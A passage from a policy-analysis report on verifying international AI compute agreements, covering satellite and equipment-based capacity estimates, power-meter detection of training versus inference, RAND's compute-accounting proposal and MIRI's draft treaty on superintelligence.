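One of the model's best matches is at Google's Omaha site. A satellite image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers at 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of heat for every 3 gallons per minute, so the permitted flow amounts to about 212 MW.

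But Epoch AI puts the building's IT power at only 79 MW. Even after adding 20% to that figure for cooling and losses, the towers could remove more than twice as much heat as the whole building produces. Spare towers, hot weather and room for later chips could each explain part of the difference. The Omaha match shows that analysts can estimate a cooling tower's capacity from its fans, but it is much weaker evidence that they can estimate the computing capacity inside the building.

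At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the first building 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter of that figure. The mistake is understandable, because the site has 172 fans 20 feet (6 meters) across, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*. They are slightly larger than the tower fans in Omaha. But a cooling tower gets most of its effect from evaporating water, so each of its fans can carry away far more heat than a similar fan that blows air over closed pipes. Analysts noticed the mistake because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might have missed an error of 50%.

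The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious external fans. These buildings can still hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips need more power in less space. For now, a roof without visible cooling equipment is poor evidence that a building has no AI chips.

Researchers differ on how useful satellite images are, but their positions are compatible. In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the number and type of chips and the power they use are hard to determine from images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts that chips can't be seen from above, but argues that images can be used to check construction and broadly estimate capacity. An error of 40% is acceptable for tracking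 the industry's growth, but too large for an inspector looking for a hidden cluster that uses a tenth of a campus's power.

### Generators and substations as cross-checks

A site's backup generators can often carry its peak load, and air-quality permits usually list their number and size. At the largest AI data centers, however, backup capacity increasingly falls far below peak load. Since a training run can survive an outage, the owner may decide that full backup isn't worth the money. Pollution rules in the United States also discourage large diesel plants. Epoch AI notes that gigawatt-scale backup generation could pass the threshold for stricter permits within a few hours of use.

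Abilene has ten gas turbines on site. According to Cleanview, permit documents list their combined initial capacity as 360 MW, less than a third of the 1.2 GW planned for the campus. Someone who assumed the turbines covered the full load would estimate about 257 MW of IT power instead of 824 MW. The site also has a permit for diesel generators, so the turbines may not be its only backup.

The turbines could also make the site look larger than it is. A permit application describes them as "primary and backup power", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Natural gas plant planned for Stargate AI data center campus*. They would raise the campus's total supply from 1.2 to nearly 1.6 GW if they run alongside the grid, but add nothing to its normal supply if they run only when the grid fails. An inspector would have to check fuel deliveries or turbine meters to find out which.

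Substations are a better guide to the peak load, though they also have spare capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the two buildings of Abilene's first phase need 288 MW at full load, but the original substation was rated at 200 MW. Mortenson brought in another transformer in 2024, which probably made up much of the difference, and the turbines could have supplied the rest. The transformers' nameplates would show the substation's capacity more accurately than the project's headline figure.

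In some places, inspectors can't see the substation from above. It may be inside a building, as is common in China and sometimes happens in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and its cables may run underground, as they did at Tarmiya.

### What inspectors learn from the equipment itself

An inspector on site can read a machine's type and model from its nameplate, which would have prevented the mistake in Wisconsin. Inside the building, the inspector can also find the water-cooled chillers that satellites miss and see which units are spares. The cooling formula has no separate term for spares. Because Epoch AI tuned its model against real sites, the estimates may allow for an ordinary number of spares, but they would not allow for an unusual number.

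The rated capacity of turbines and chillers depends on operating conditions. A notice from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality lists five of Abilene's turbines at 34.1 MW each, while Grid Status' *Hype or Hyperscale* uses the maker's figure of 36.8 MW for the same model. Air temperature may explain the difference, since gas turbines produce less power in hot weather. A chiller can remove more heat when it supplies warmer water, and liquid-cooled chips can often use fairly warm water. An inspector should therefore record the temperatures assumed in each rating and recalculate the capacity for the conditions at the site.

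Purchase records show what equipment the site has received, including items indoors or still in crates, and when it arrived. But one order can cover several sites. According to Grid Status, Crusoe agreed to acquire 29 turbines of the same model for several projects. An inspector who assigned all 29 to Abilene would credit the site with about 990 MW from these turbines, when the five there supply about 170 MW.

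An inspector who relied on delivery papers could overcount the transformers at the new Abilene substation. Mortenson used temporary units for three of the five main transformers so that the site could have power sooner, and planned to replace them by October 2026. The papers might then list eight transformers for a yard that holds five. This explanation is innocent and easy to check, but the inspector should still find out where the three temporary units went.

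Suppliers are also not always independent of the buyer. According to Crusoe's report, the company owns a factory business that makes switchgear and other electrical equipment for its data centers. In such a case, the inspector would want records from the factory's own suppliers, such as those that sold it breakers and copper.

Commissioning tests show how much load the installed equipment can carry when it runs together. Before servers arrive, engineers usually connect load banks, which are large electric heaters that simulate the servers' load, and check whether the power and cooling systems can handle the design load. They also switch off individual units to see whether the spares take over. The results can show which equipment limits the site's capacity, which an inspector might miss by adding up nameplate ratings. At Abilene, Mortenson coordinated several trial energizations as parts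 of the campus went through commissioning, so an inspector could have attended.

A test gives only a lower bound on a system's capacity, though. An operator planning diversion could test a 40 MW hall at its declared 20 MW. Inspectors would have to compare the test load with the nameplate ratings and ask for an explanation or a second test if the two were far apart.

With good records, an inspector might know a building's capacity to within a few percent, instead of 40%. The inspector would then know how much computing the building could power, but not how much it contains. Honest operators often leave half of their capacity unused. At Abilene, buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in satellite images on 24 March 2026, but Oracle posted a month later that 200 MW was in operation, which corresponds to only the first two buildings. For at least some weeks, the campus seems to have had enough outdoor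 equipment for twice as much computing as it was running.

The equipment also leaves some doubt about which chips are installed. The chillers at buildings 3 and 4 are slightly larger than those at the first two. Epoch AI takes this as a sign of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which need more power. Yet Oracle's total still implies an average of 103 MW per building. Oracle may have quoted the original design figure, or the larger chillers may just provide more reserve cooling. An inspector could open a server and read the label on the chip.

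### When the type of equipment contradicts the declaration

Inspectors can learn more from the type of equipment than from the amount. By Epoch AI's factors, a rack of 72 GB200 chips draws about 132 kW, roughly thirteen times as much as an ordinary rack. The Uptime Institute, which advises the data-center industry, reports that operators typically cool racks of up to 20 or 25 kW with air from units around the edge of the room. Cooling units close to the racks can handle up to about 50 kW per rack, and above that operators typically use liquid.

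Suppose a state declares a 10 MW hall for ordinary cloud services such as email and file storage. At 10 kW per rack, the hall should have about 1,000 racks. An inspector who found places for only 76, each with coolant pipes and a 132 kW power connection, would have good reason to doubt the declaration. The inspector wouldn't need to estimate how much surplus capacity is normal, since the hall's total power could match the declaration exactly.

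Some honest operators would still have such a hall, because scientific computing can also need liquid cooling and a company might prepare a hall for AI customers it hopes to attract. But liquid cooling restricts which computers a hall can hold, and the Uptime Institute says operators usually adopt new cooling methods only when new equipment needs them. An operator with a real plan to attract AI customers should have budgets or sales documents that mention the plan.

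The absence of liquid cooling proves much less. Operators can cool servers with older H100 chips by air if they put only a few in each rack, and Amazon's buildings hold large numbers of AI chips without obvious cooling equipment outside. Liquid-cooled racks can also run in a hall without a chilled water supply, as they do at Meta's AI site. Inspectors would also have to periodically update how much power per rack they consider suspicious. Gradient Flow's *AI’s Design Constraints You Can’t Abstract Away* cites projections of 650 kW per rack for future chips, so a 130 kW rack may one day be ordinary.

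If the state had declared the hall for AI inference, an inspector would expect to find the same 76 liquid-cooled racks. The inspector could count them and confirm the declared number, but still not know whether the hall was serving users or training a new model.

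## A simulated power meter: telling training from declared inference

A hall's electricity use may help inspectors tell whether its chips are serving users or training a new model. Metered energy totals over a day or a month give a rough idea of how much computing a site did. Readings taken several times a second may also show what kind of computing it was, because training usually makes power rise and fall in a steady rhythm and inference usually doesn't.

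According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), energy totals alone only weakly limit how much computing an operator could hide. The energy a chip uses per operation varies widely with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so very different amounts of computing can use the same total energy. Inspectors could narrow the range considerably by rerunning the declared work on their own chips, if they also knew the conditions under which the operator's chips ran. The three researchers treat the kind of computing being done as a separate question, which they address in another paper.

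### Why training has a rhythm

A large training run splits each batch of data among thousands of chips. Each chip calculates how the model should change to fit its share of the data, and then the chips exchange and combine these results before starting the next batch. The chips use a lot of power while calculating and less while exchanging results. Because they wait for one another, their power use rises and falls together.

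Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modeled this cycle using published measurements. In their model, the cycle repeats at 0.5 to 1.5 hertz (Hz), or times per second. The chips spend 55 to 80% of each cycle calculating, and power drops by about 30% while they exchange results. If Meta's 150 MW site ran a single training job, its load might therefore swing by about 45 MW roughly once a second. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* similarly reports swings of tens or even hundreds of megawatts, with the same pattern at the rack, the data center and the utility connection.

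Inference requests arrive at different times and need answers of different lengths. The software that serves them adds and drops requests at every step, so even one server has no constant rhythm, and separate servers aren't synchronized. The Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) also says inference does not create patterns like training's.

At least one utility has recorded such a rhythm from outside. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reports that Dominion's year of fast grid measurements in Virginia contained a load that rose and fell at about 0.40 Hz. Engineers first mistook it for a grid stability problem.

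### The simulated site

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether an inspector could find the rhythm with a meter that the operator doesn't control. They had no recordings from a real multi-chip site, so they simulated one, using Ko and Zhu's model for the training jobs. One main training run took 90% of the peak power, while four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs shared the other 10%. In the comparison case, inference replaced the main run and the eight small jobs stayed.

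Ko and Zhu had not modeled inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own model of it. Their inference load has random fluctuations, slow changes in the mix of requests and short bursts when a server processes a new prompt. They deliberately made it noisy by treating all the inference as one serving system. At a real site, the fluctuations of many independent servers would partly cancel out. The combined load of 100 such servers would fluctuate only a tenth as much, relative to its size, as the load of one. Real inference may therefore be less noisy than the simulation, which would make training easier to detect.

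The simulation uses the power figures of a single accelerator board, with a peak of 850 watts on top of a constant 250 watts. Kimpson and colleagues argue that the scale doesn't matter, because the workloads' own fluctuations are far larger than the meter's noise. That seems right for the noise, but the constant 250 watts is a bigger simplification, because the pumps and fans at a real site also speed up and slow down.

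### Following a rhythm that drifts

The rhythm of a real training run changes over time because one slow chip holds up all the others, and overheating or a congested network can slow the whole run for anywhere from seconds to hours. A test for a single fixed frequency can then lose the signal, so Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers use to follow a faint tone as its pitch changes.

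The tracker works on five minutes of meter readings at a time. It cuts them into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. The contrast of a frequency is the logarithm of its strength divided by the typical strength in the same piece. The tracker then looks for the path through the 36 pieces, one frequency per piece, with the highest score:

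Score = (sum of the contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps the path moves) ÷ 36

Subtracting the steps favors a rhythm that changes slowly. Random noise also has strong frequencies, but they jump around, so a path that follows them loses points. The tracker reports training when the score exceeds about 0.91. A rhythm that never moved would reach that score at about 2.5 times the typical strength. One inference recording in the paper scored 0.73.

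Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of the inference recordings would cause a false alarm. The tracker detected every training recording when the drift was small or moderate, and 96% at the largest drift they tried. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift. Each result comes from 200 simulated training recordings and 200 simulated inference recordings, so the 1% false-alarm rate is based on only two false alarms.

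Even if the false-alarm rate were truly 1%, it would be too high for an inspector who acted on every alarm. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the evidence from all the windows in a day, which cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% per day-long run. Choosing the threshold involves the same trade-off as at Rokkasho.

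### How fast the meter must be

A meter that records one total every 15 minutes would average hundreds of training cycles into one number. The simulation shows how much faster it has to be:

| Readings per second | Averaging time | Training windows detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | None | About 100% |
| 2 | None | About 100% |
| 1 | None | 33% |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |

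An inspector therefore needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second would hide a one-second cycle, because the readings would all be about the same, however often the meter took them.

Two readings a second is a bare minimum. At that rate, a rhythm faster than 1 Hz appears at a false, lower frequency. The tracker can still find it there, but other fast oscillations can show up in the same range. Cheerla describes one of about 14.7 Hz that came from UPS units at a data center in Dominion's area and lasted about two hours. With two instantaneous readings a second, it would look like a 0.7 Hz rhythm, well inside the tracker's search range. A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling avoids this problem, but it needs about 3.4 readings a second to cover the tracker's whole search range. A somewhat faster meter would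 probably cost little compared with investigating a false alarm.

### When training is only part of the load

A state that diverts spare capacity would probably run training beside a real inference service. In the earlier example, a steady 29 MW load could hide 2,000 to 4,000 chips, which would draw about 20 to 40% of the site's IT power.

Kimpson and colleagues varied the main run's share of peak power between 90% and 20%, and the tracker detected every recording. However, the rest of the load in this test was not inference. As the main run's share shrank, small training and fine-tuning runs, whose power also rises and falls in cycles, grew to fill the gap. At a 20% share, each of the four fine-tuning runs used 10% of peak power. The simulated power of a fine-tuning run drops by 80% in each cycle, compared with 30% for training, so each fine-tuning run swung by about 8% of peak power and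 the main run by only 6%. The tracker may therefore have been following one of the fine-tuning runs.

A separate test more closely resembled diversion. It mixed a training run with an equal share of unrelated work, and all three detection methods flagged every recording. But those methods used more than the tracker's score, and half is a large share. The simulation therefore doesn't show how well the tracker would detect a 20% training run in a hall that otherwise serves users, though that would be easy to test.

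### An operator who tries to hide

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways an operator might disguise training, and most barely reduced detection by the tracker. The strongest strategy they found evaded detection in 13% of day-long runs. Longer observation with the same test would not have caught most of those runs.

But hiding training this way took 93% more compute to reach the same result in a small-scale experiment. If large models needed the same proportion of extra compute, a run of 10^25 FLOP that takes about two weeks on 9,000 hidden chips would take nearly four, which would give inspectors more time to notice it in other ways. The experiment used a model with only 30 million parameters, so the extra compute needed for frontier models could be quite different.

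### What measured chips show

The H100 recordings that Vercellino and colleagues published in 2026 allow a partial check of the simulation. They contain ten readings a second, which is more than the tracker needs, but the readings come from the chips and processors rather than an outside meter.

In the recordings of a language model being fine-tuned, power rises for about three minutes while the job loads, then fluctuates quickly as the chips alternate between calculating and moving data. The fluctuations grow in proportion to the number of servers, so they are eight times as large with 16 servers as with 2. If the servers fluctuated independently, the increase would be less than threefold. This supports the assumption that the power draw of all the chips in one job rises and falls together, at least up to 64 chips.

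The rhythm was apparently slower than in the simulation. The reported run times and numbers of evaluations imply that each step took very roughly 4 seconds on 16 servers and 10 seconds on two. The tracker searches no lower than 0.3 Hz, or one cycle every 3.3 seconds, so it would miss rhythms this slow. This job spent extra time moving data to ordinary memory, so it may not be typical. But *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) also cites measured swings that repeat anywhere from once a second to once every tens of seconds. Inspectors would do well to search lower frequencies too, which would require the tracker to use pieces longer than 16 seconds.

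The image-generation model had the largest power swings, between about 12 and 48 kW on 16 servers. These swings occurred mainly during evaluation, when training paused and the model generated test images. An inference service also generates images, though here 64 chips were working on one job. Large swings alone are therefore poor evidence of training.

Vercellino and colleagues recorded ordinary inference by running a chatbot model on one server with a steady stream of requests. The server's power draw leveled off near 2.8 kW at 25 requests a second, apart from some sudden drops. This is consistent with inference having no steady rhythm, but a test of one server can't establish whether power draw stays unsynchronized across a whole hall of servers. The recordings are public, so other researchers could run the tracker on them.

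### Other causes of the same rhythm

The tracker detects power that rises and falls on a regular schedule, which loads other than training can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues tested five such loads, including a repetitive calculation unrelated to AI, a chip's power controller and inference requests that arrive in regular bursts. Their three detection methods classified at least 97% of these recordings as training. One of the loads did all the work of training and then discarded the result, which no power meter could distinguish from actual training.

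Some of these loads could easily occur at an honest site. A company that runs a large set of test questions through a model overnight may process them in equal batches, with a pause after each. The power controller on a single A100 chip also produced a rhythm between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. The controllers of thousands of chips should not be synchronized, so this signal should fade at the scale of a site. Inspectors could keep a list of each site's known rhythms, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments, but compiling it would require access to the equipment.

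Inspectors would also need to set the alarm threshold for each site, because the published threshold comes from simulated inference. To set it, they would need a power recording that they know contains no training, without relying on the operator's word.

The method is of little use at a site that has declared some training. If a state may fine-tune models or run training below a FLOP limit, the tracker will also respond to those jobs. It can't show whether the rhythm comes from a declared or an undeclared run, or how large the run is. To determine that, inspectors would need compute accounting based on records of the declared work. A fast meter is most useful where the declaration is simple, such as a hall that only serves users.

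### Equipment that smooths the load

Grid companies dislike the rhythm because it can damage generators and disturb other customers. Southern Company, a US utility, limits a large site's power swings to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, according to Cheerla. A single training job at Meta's site would probably exceed that limit without smoothing.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes ways to smooth power use through software, the chips and the building's equipment. Nvidia's GB200 generation has built-in controls that can slow changes in power and keep it above a minimum. *EasyRider* (2026) and *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) propose equipment that smooths the load at each rack, before the fluctuations reach the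 rest of the building.

An inspector therefore can't treat smoothing equipment as a sign of concealment. A load that meets a grid limit may also still show the rhythm. A swing just under 10 MW would be more than 6% of a 150 MW load, which a meter could easily measure. Storage that evened out the load completely would hide the rhythm from any meter on its grid side, but Kimpson and colleagues did not model that case.

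Inspectors can solve this by measuring power between the storage and the chips, where the load still varies. A meter on the storage would also work, because the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the racks, the sensors would have to be there too, so inspectors would need many more of them and closer access to the operator's hardware.

### Which power sources to measure

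Some sites will need more than a meter at the grid connection. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) considers sites that could run entirely on their own generation and storage. For such a site, the grid meter could read zero. Inspectors need a balance that covers every source:

Site use = grid supply + on-site generation + battery discharge − battery charging − exports

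Suppose a site takes 60 MW from the grid and generates 30 MW with gas turbines while its batteries charge at 5 MW. It is using 85 MW. An inspector who read only the grid meter would miss 25 MW, which by the earlier factors could supply about 8,500 GB200 chips.

A site may draw grid power over more than one line, since a second feeder keeps it running if the first fails. Inspectors would have to find every feeder, including underground ones like the line that supplied Tarmiya, and meter or seal each one. Design information verification would make this much easier.

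Backup power causes a related problem. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW of data-center load in the PJM region switched to backup supply after a single grid fault. The grid company saw that load disappear, although many of the computers presumably kept running. Cheerla notes that readings at the grid connection can look identical whether the computers do less work or switch to backup. A sudden drop therefore doesn't show that a cluster has stopped, and the backup generators need meters too.

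Ordinary meters on all these sources would be enough to measure total energy. Detecting training requires a fast meter on each source, because a turbine could supply one hall while the grid supplies the rest. If several sources feed the same hall, the meters' clocks also have to agree to within a small fraction of a second, or the rhythm could blur when inspectors add the readings.

As with energy totals, metering each hall separately would help, because a 1 MW training run is 0.1% of the load on a 1,000 MW campus but 20% in a 5 MW hall. The operator might object that fast readings reveal when it trains new models and how efficiently. To reduce that concern, inspectors could have the meter report only the tracker's score and keep the raw readings under seal.

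### Sensors closer to the chips

A probe on a chip's power cable gives far more detail than a site meter. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the current of one Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. Its 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Its classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the brief model update at the end of each step. Detection rates fell for some disguised training, but an extra rule recovered most of the loss.

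*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what the declared work looks like, rather than what training looks like, and flags everything else. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows, including disguised ones. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

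This approach might eventually help at sites with declared training, but Kimpson tested it only with inference and idle time as the declared work. Both studies used a single chip, and a large site has tens of thousands, so inspectors would probably have to move a limited number of probes around at random. The monitor also depends on the quality of the recording it learns from. If inspectors leave out some of the declared work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, which at least reveals the mistake. If the operator manages to run training during the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong.

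## Two inspection proposals: RAND's compute accounting and MIRI's draft agreement

A fast power meter may show that a hall is training a model. But if the site is allowed to do some training, inspectors also need to know whether the declared jobs explain all the computing its chips did. Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which inspectors estimate the total from outside the chips and compare it with the work the operator has declared.

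### Adding up the chips' work

Inspectors start by counting chip-hours. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, and cloud companies already bill customers in this unit. An electricity meter on the supply to each server can show when its chips are active, and seals and cameras can reveal tampering with the meter.

The operator then declares its jobs and provides the code, the data and, for training, checkpoints (copies of the model saved along the way). Inspectors rerun a random sample. For a training run, they pick two neighboring checkpoints, repeat the training between them and check whether the result roughly matches the later checkpoint. For a service that answers users, they repeat a sample of the requests.

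Finally, inspectors count the operations in the jobs they have verified and convert them to chip-hours:

Chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (chip's top speed per hour × share of top speed used)

Suppose the 10,000 declared GB200 chips from the earlier example are active for 30 days, for a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform about 9 × 10^18 operations an hour at top speed. The operator declares jobs totaling 2.7 × 10^25 operations, and the reruns support the declaration. If the jobs ran at half the chips' top speed, they took 6 million chip-hours, which leaves 1.2 million unexplained. At that same speed, the chips could have performed another 5.4 × 10^24 operations in the unexplained chip-hours, more than five times the lowest training limit researchers have proposed.

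Random reruns are good at catching large fabrications. If the operator had made up a sixth of its declared work, 25 random samples would include at least one fabricated piece about 99% of the time. Reruns are much worse at catching rare discrepancies, such as when an operator presents records of separate jobs as one continuous run. Baker and colleagues therefore add less demanding tests that inspectors can apply to every part of a run. Inspectors also have to check that the operator didn't pad the declared work with near-duplicate jobs or useless calculations. Baker and colleagues expect the useless calculations to be the hardest to rule out.

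Code, data and models are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, so few operators would hand them to foreign inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning the jobs on a small "trusted cluster". The inspectors would supply and guard its computers, while the operator would control everything that leaves the room, which could be just a pass or fail result. States would still have to build these clusters and much of the sensor equipment.

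### Why the accounts won't balance exactly

The example's result depends heavily on the assumption that the jobs used 50% of the chips' top speed. If they used 42%, they account for all 7.2 million chip-hours. According to Baker and colleagues, the share can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and how well engineers have tuned the software. About 50% is common for training.

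Assuming too low a share lets operators hide work, while an inspector who assumes too much will accuse honest operators. Baker and colleagues prefer to err on the high side and help honest operators reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation. A government might object to teaching a rival to get more out of its chips, though Baker and colleagues point out that the possible gains are limited.

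Inspectors could instead estimate the operations from the chips' power draw, but Kimpson and colleagues found that energy totals only weakly limit how many operations the chips could have run. Training software also often repeats a calculation because storing the earlier result would be slower. Suppose inspectors estimate 3.2 × 10^25 operations from the power readings, and the agreement lets operators count 10% extra for repeats. With that allowance, the declared jobs account for 2.97 × 10^25 operations, leaving 2.3 × 10^24 unexplained. A stricter allowance would leave less room for hidden work but force honest operators to train less efficiently.

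A third method compares the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern the declared job should produce. It complements counting chip-hours, because an operator who secretly makes a job more efficient might also change its power pattern.

More sensors would reduce the error. The 10,000 chips in the example would fill about 139 racks, and inspectors could install one sensor per rack or one per chip. Measuring each chip precisely may require altering the servers, and measuring every chip worldwide would take millions of devices. Baker and colleagues conclude that external sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a relatively small share of undeclared computing. The unexplained 5.4 × 10^24 operations would be a serious problem under a limit of 10^24 operations but would amount to only about half a percent of a limit of 10^27.

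Network monitoring could settle some questions that a power meter can't, such as whether a power draw that rises and falls as it does in training really comes from training. Devices on the cables between servers would record random samples of the traffic, since a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds. Inspectors would check whether the samples fit the declared jobs, which would require a way to read encrypted traffic. Baker and colleagues describe proving from such records that a cluster ran only the declared work as an unsolved problem.

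### Other work and unclear results

AI chips can also run physics simulations and other non-AI work. Baker and colleagues suggest that an operator could move such jobs to ordinary processors, or do the same task with a neural network so that the usual checks apply. Inspectors could also rerun part of a simulation from its saved states, or read the code if it isn't sensitive. They could question implausible claims too, such as an AI company saying it had spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

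If 1.2 million chip-hours remain unexplained after these checks, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors first ask the operator about them. If the answer doesn't resolve the discrepancy, inspectors could rerun more jobs from the hall in question and interview more of its staff. Later steps include letting people inspect the operator's secrets directly and, in an extreme case, demanding that some clusters shut down during the investigation. Partial penalties could also discourage a state from building up a large violation out of many ambiguous ones. A focused investigation takes the operator's time and money, which gives it a reason to keep good records.

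These steps suit an oversized site well, because a contract or a chip order can often confirm an innocent explanation for spare capacity. A demand to shut down would be hard to justify by spare capacity alone.

### Chips outside the accounts

A more basic limitation of compute accounting at an oversized site is that it covers only the chips inspectors know about. If a state put another 9,000 chips in a separate hall, the sensors on the declared chips would not register them, and the declared accounts could still balance.

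Baker and colleagues treat undeclared clusters as a separate problem. Their main technical proposal is to track random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. They also rely on human sources, through interviews, whistleblower programs and national intelligence. People who build, run or supply a data center may know about a hidden hall even if they know nothing about AI. How well these human sources work depends on how many people a state needs for the project and how loyal they are.

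They list design checks, supplier information and workload classification (telling training from inference, for example by power draw) among 15 supplementary methods. A method is supplementary if it can't fully answer any of the main questions about compliance, or if a state could clearly get around it even when inspectors carry it out well. Workload classification is on the list because it is too coarse. An agreement may forbid only some kinds of training. Developers also increasingly train models on data that other models generate, so a hall doing only inference may be contributing to a training run.

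That ranking makes sense for an agreement as a whole, since inspectors can't tell from a floor plan what a chip is computing or from a supplier's invoice where a chiller is now. But design checks should rank higher when the concern is a second cluster at a declared site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that a 10 MW computing facility fits in roughly 2,000 square meters. At that density, the 19 MW of spare IT power in the earlier example would need about 3,800 square meters, a room roughly 60 by 63 meters. Inspectors who measured the building inside and out could hardly miss a gap that large.

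Newer racks need less floor space for the same power, so inspectors should also trace the power, cooling and fiber connections to each room. They can photograph these connections during construction, before walls and floors cover them, and compare the photographs with what they see on later visits. Repeat visits matter because an operator could turn a storeroom into a computer hall after the first inspection.

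Design checks also have the advantage of being available now. Baker and colleagues think these checks need no significant research, unlike the sensors and trusted clusters. In the first years of an agreement, inspectors might have little to rely on besides design checks, interviews and intelligence. But a design check would miss undeclared racks standing openly in a declared hall, which inspectors would have to find by counting.

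A footnote in the RAND paper suggests looking for hidden power cables and unmetered generators, and comparing the measured power with the cooling and electrical equipment. This is close to the reconciliation an oversized site needs, and it could reveal a second cluster even if the chip accounts balance.

### A draft agreement built on chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025 titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. It goes further than compute accounting because it would also restrict where the chips may be located.

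Under MIRI's draft agreement, every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be housed in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. States would have 120 days to register these clusters, listing the type, quantity and location of the chips, how they are linked, and their serial numbers where available. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay in the register until somebody certified that they had been destroyed.

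At an oversized site, inspectors could use the register to check how many chips each hall should contain, and would be able to spot an extra rack by its serial numbers. But the register has no entry for power or cooling, so a state could submit a complete declaration that lists 10,000 chips in a building equipped for 19,000.

Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents because few individuals own that much hardware (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025) and because training on it is slow. Seven GB200 chips would exceed it. Scher and colleagues also calculate how long clusters of various sizes would take to reach the two training thresholds, assuming a fast number format and chips running at half their top speed. The power figures below assume about 1 kW per H100-equivalent, following Koopmanschap and Barten.

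| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 2 minutes | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 100 | 100 kW | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 16 | 16 kW | 7 days | 2 years |

Inspectors would have to count chips to enforce the 16-chip rule at a large site, because comparing power use is not precise enough. If they can predict a 29 MW load to within 1%, their error is 290 kW, enough to power 18 clusters at the 16-chip threshold. But a single cluster of that size would need two years to reach the banned level. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would need only 12 days, but it would draw 1 MW, about 3% of the site's load, so careful metering has a reasonable chance of detecting it.

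The draft would also give honest states a new reason to build oversized sites, because owners of small clusters would have to move their chips into larger monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues expect that some states would need to build more data-center space to receive them. Inspectors would then find many half-empty halls with power and cooling already in place. They could ask which chips are due to arrive in each hall and check the answer against later transfer notices. Pending transfers would not adequately explain a hall that stayed half empty for years while its owner kept adding chillers.

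### Keeping AI chips apart

Under the draft, states would "aim to avoid" housing AI chips alongside unrelated computers. Scher and colleagues compare this to the 1991 START treaty, which kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites so that each side could monitor the missiles more easily. Separation would help at an oversized site because the operator could not attribute unexplained power use to email servers or file storage if the site held only AI chips and their supporting equipment.

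The rule is weak, though, and probably has to be, because operators often house AI chips and ordinary servers together. Scher and colleagues concede in their notes that separating them may cause more trouble than monitoring a mixed site. The rule also covers only computers, so it would allow an empty hall with 19 MW of spare capacity next to the declared chips. Metering the AI halls separately would provide much of the same benefit without requiring operators to relocate anything.

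MIRI's draft agreement would let its governing council cap the yearly production of AI chips, so that no state could stockpile them, withdraw from the agreement and quickly start a large training run. It has no similar cap on data-center capacity, which seems reasonable because a hall without chips can't train anything. But a state that already has the hall needs only the chips, so inspectors should tell the council about very large surpluses of data-center capacity even when they find no violation.

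### Who may order an inspection

A member state with credible information about a suspicious site could request a challenge inspection. The host would have 24 hours to open the site, and in the meantime officials from another member state could search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

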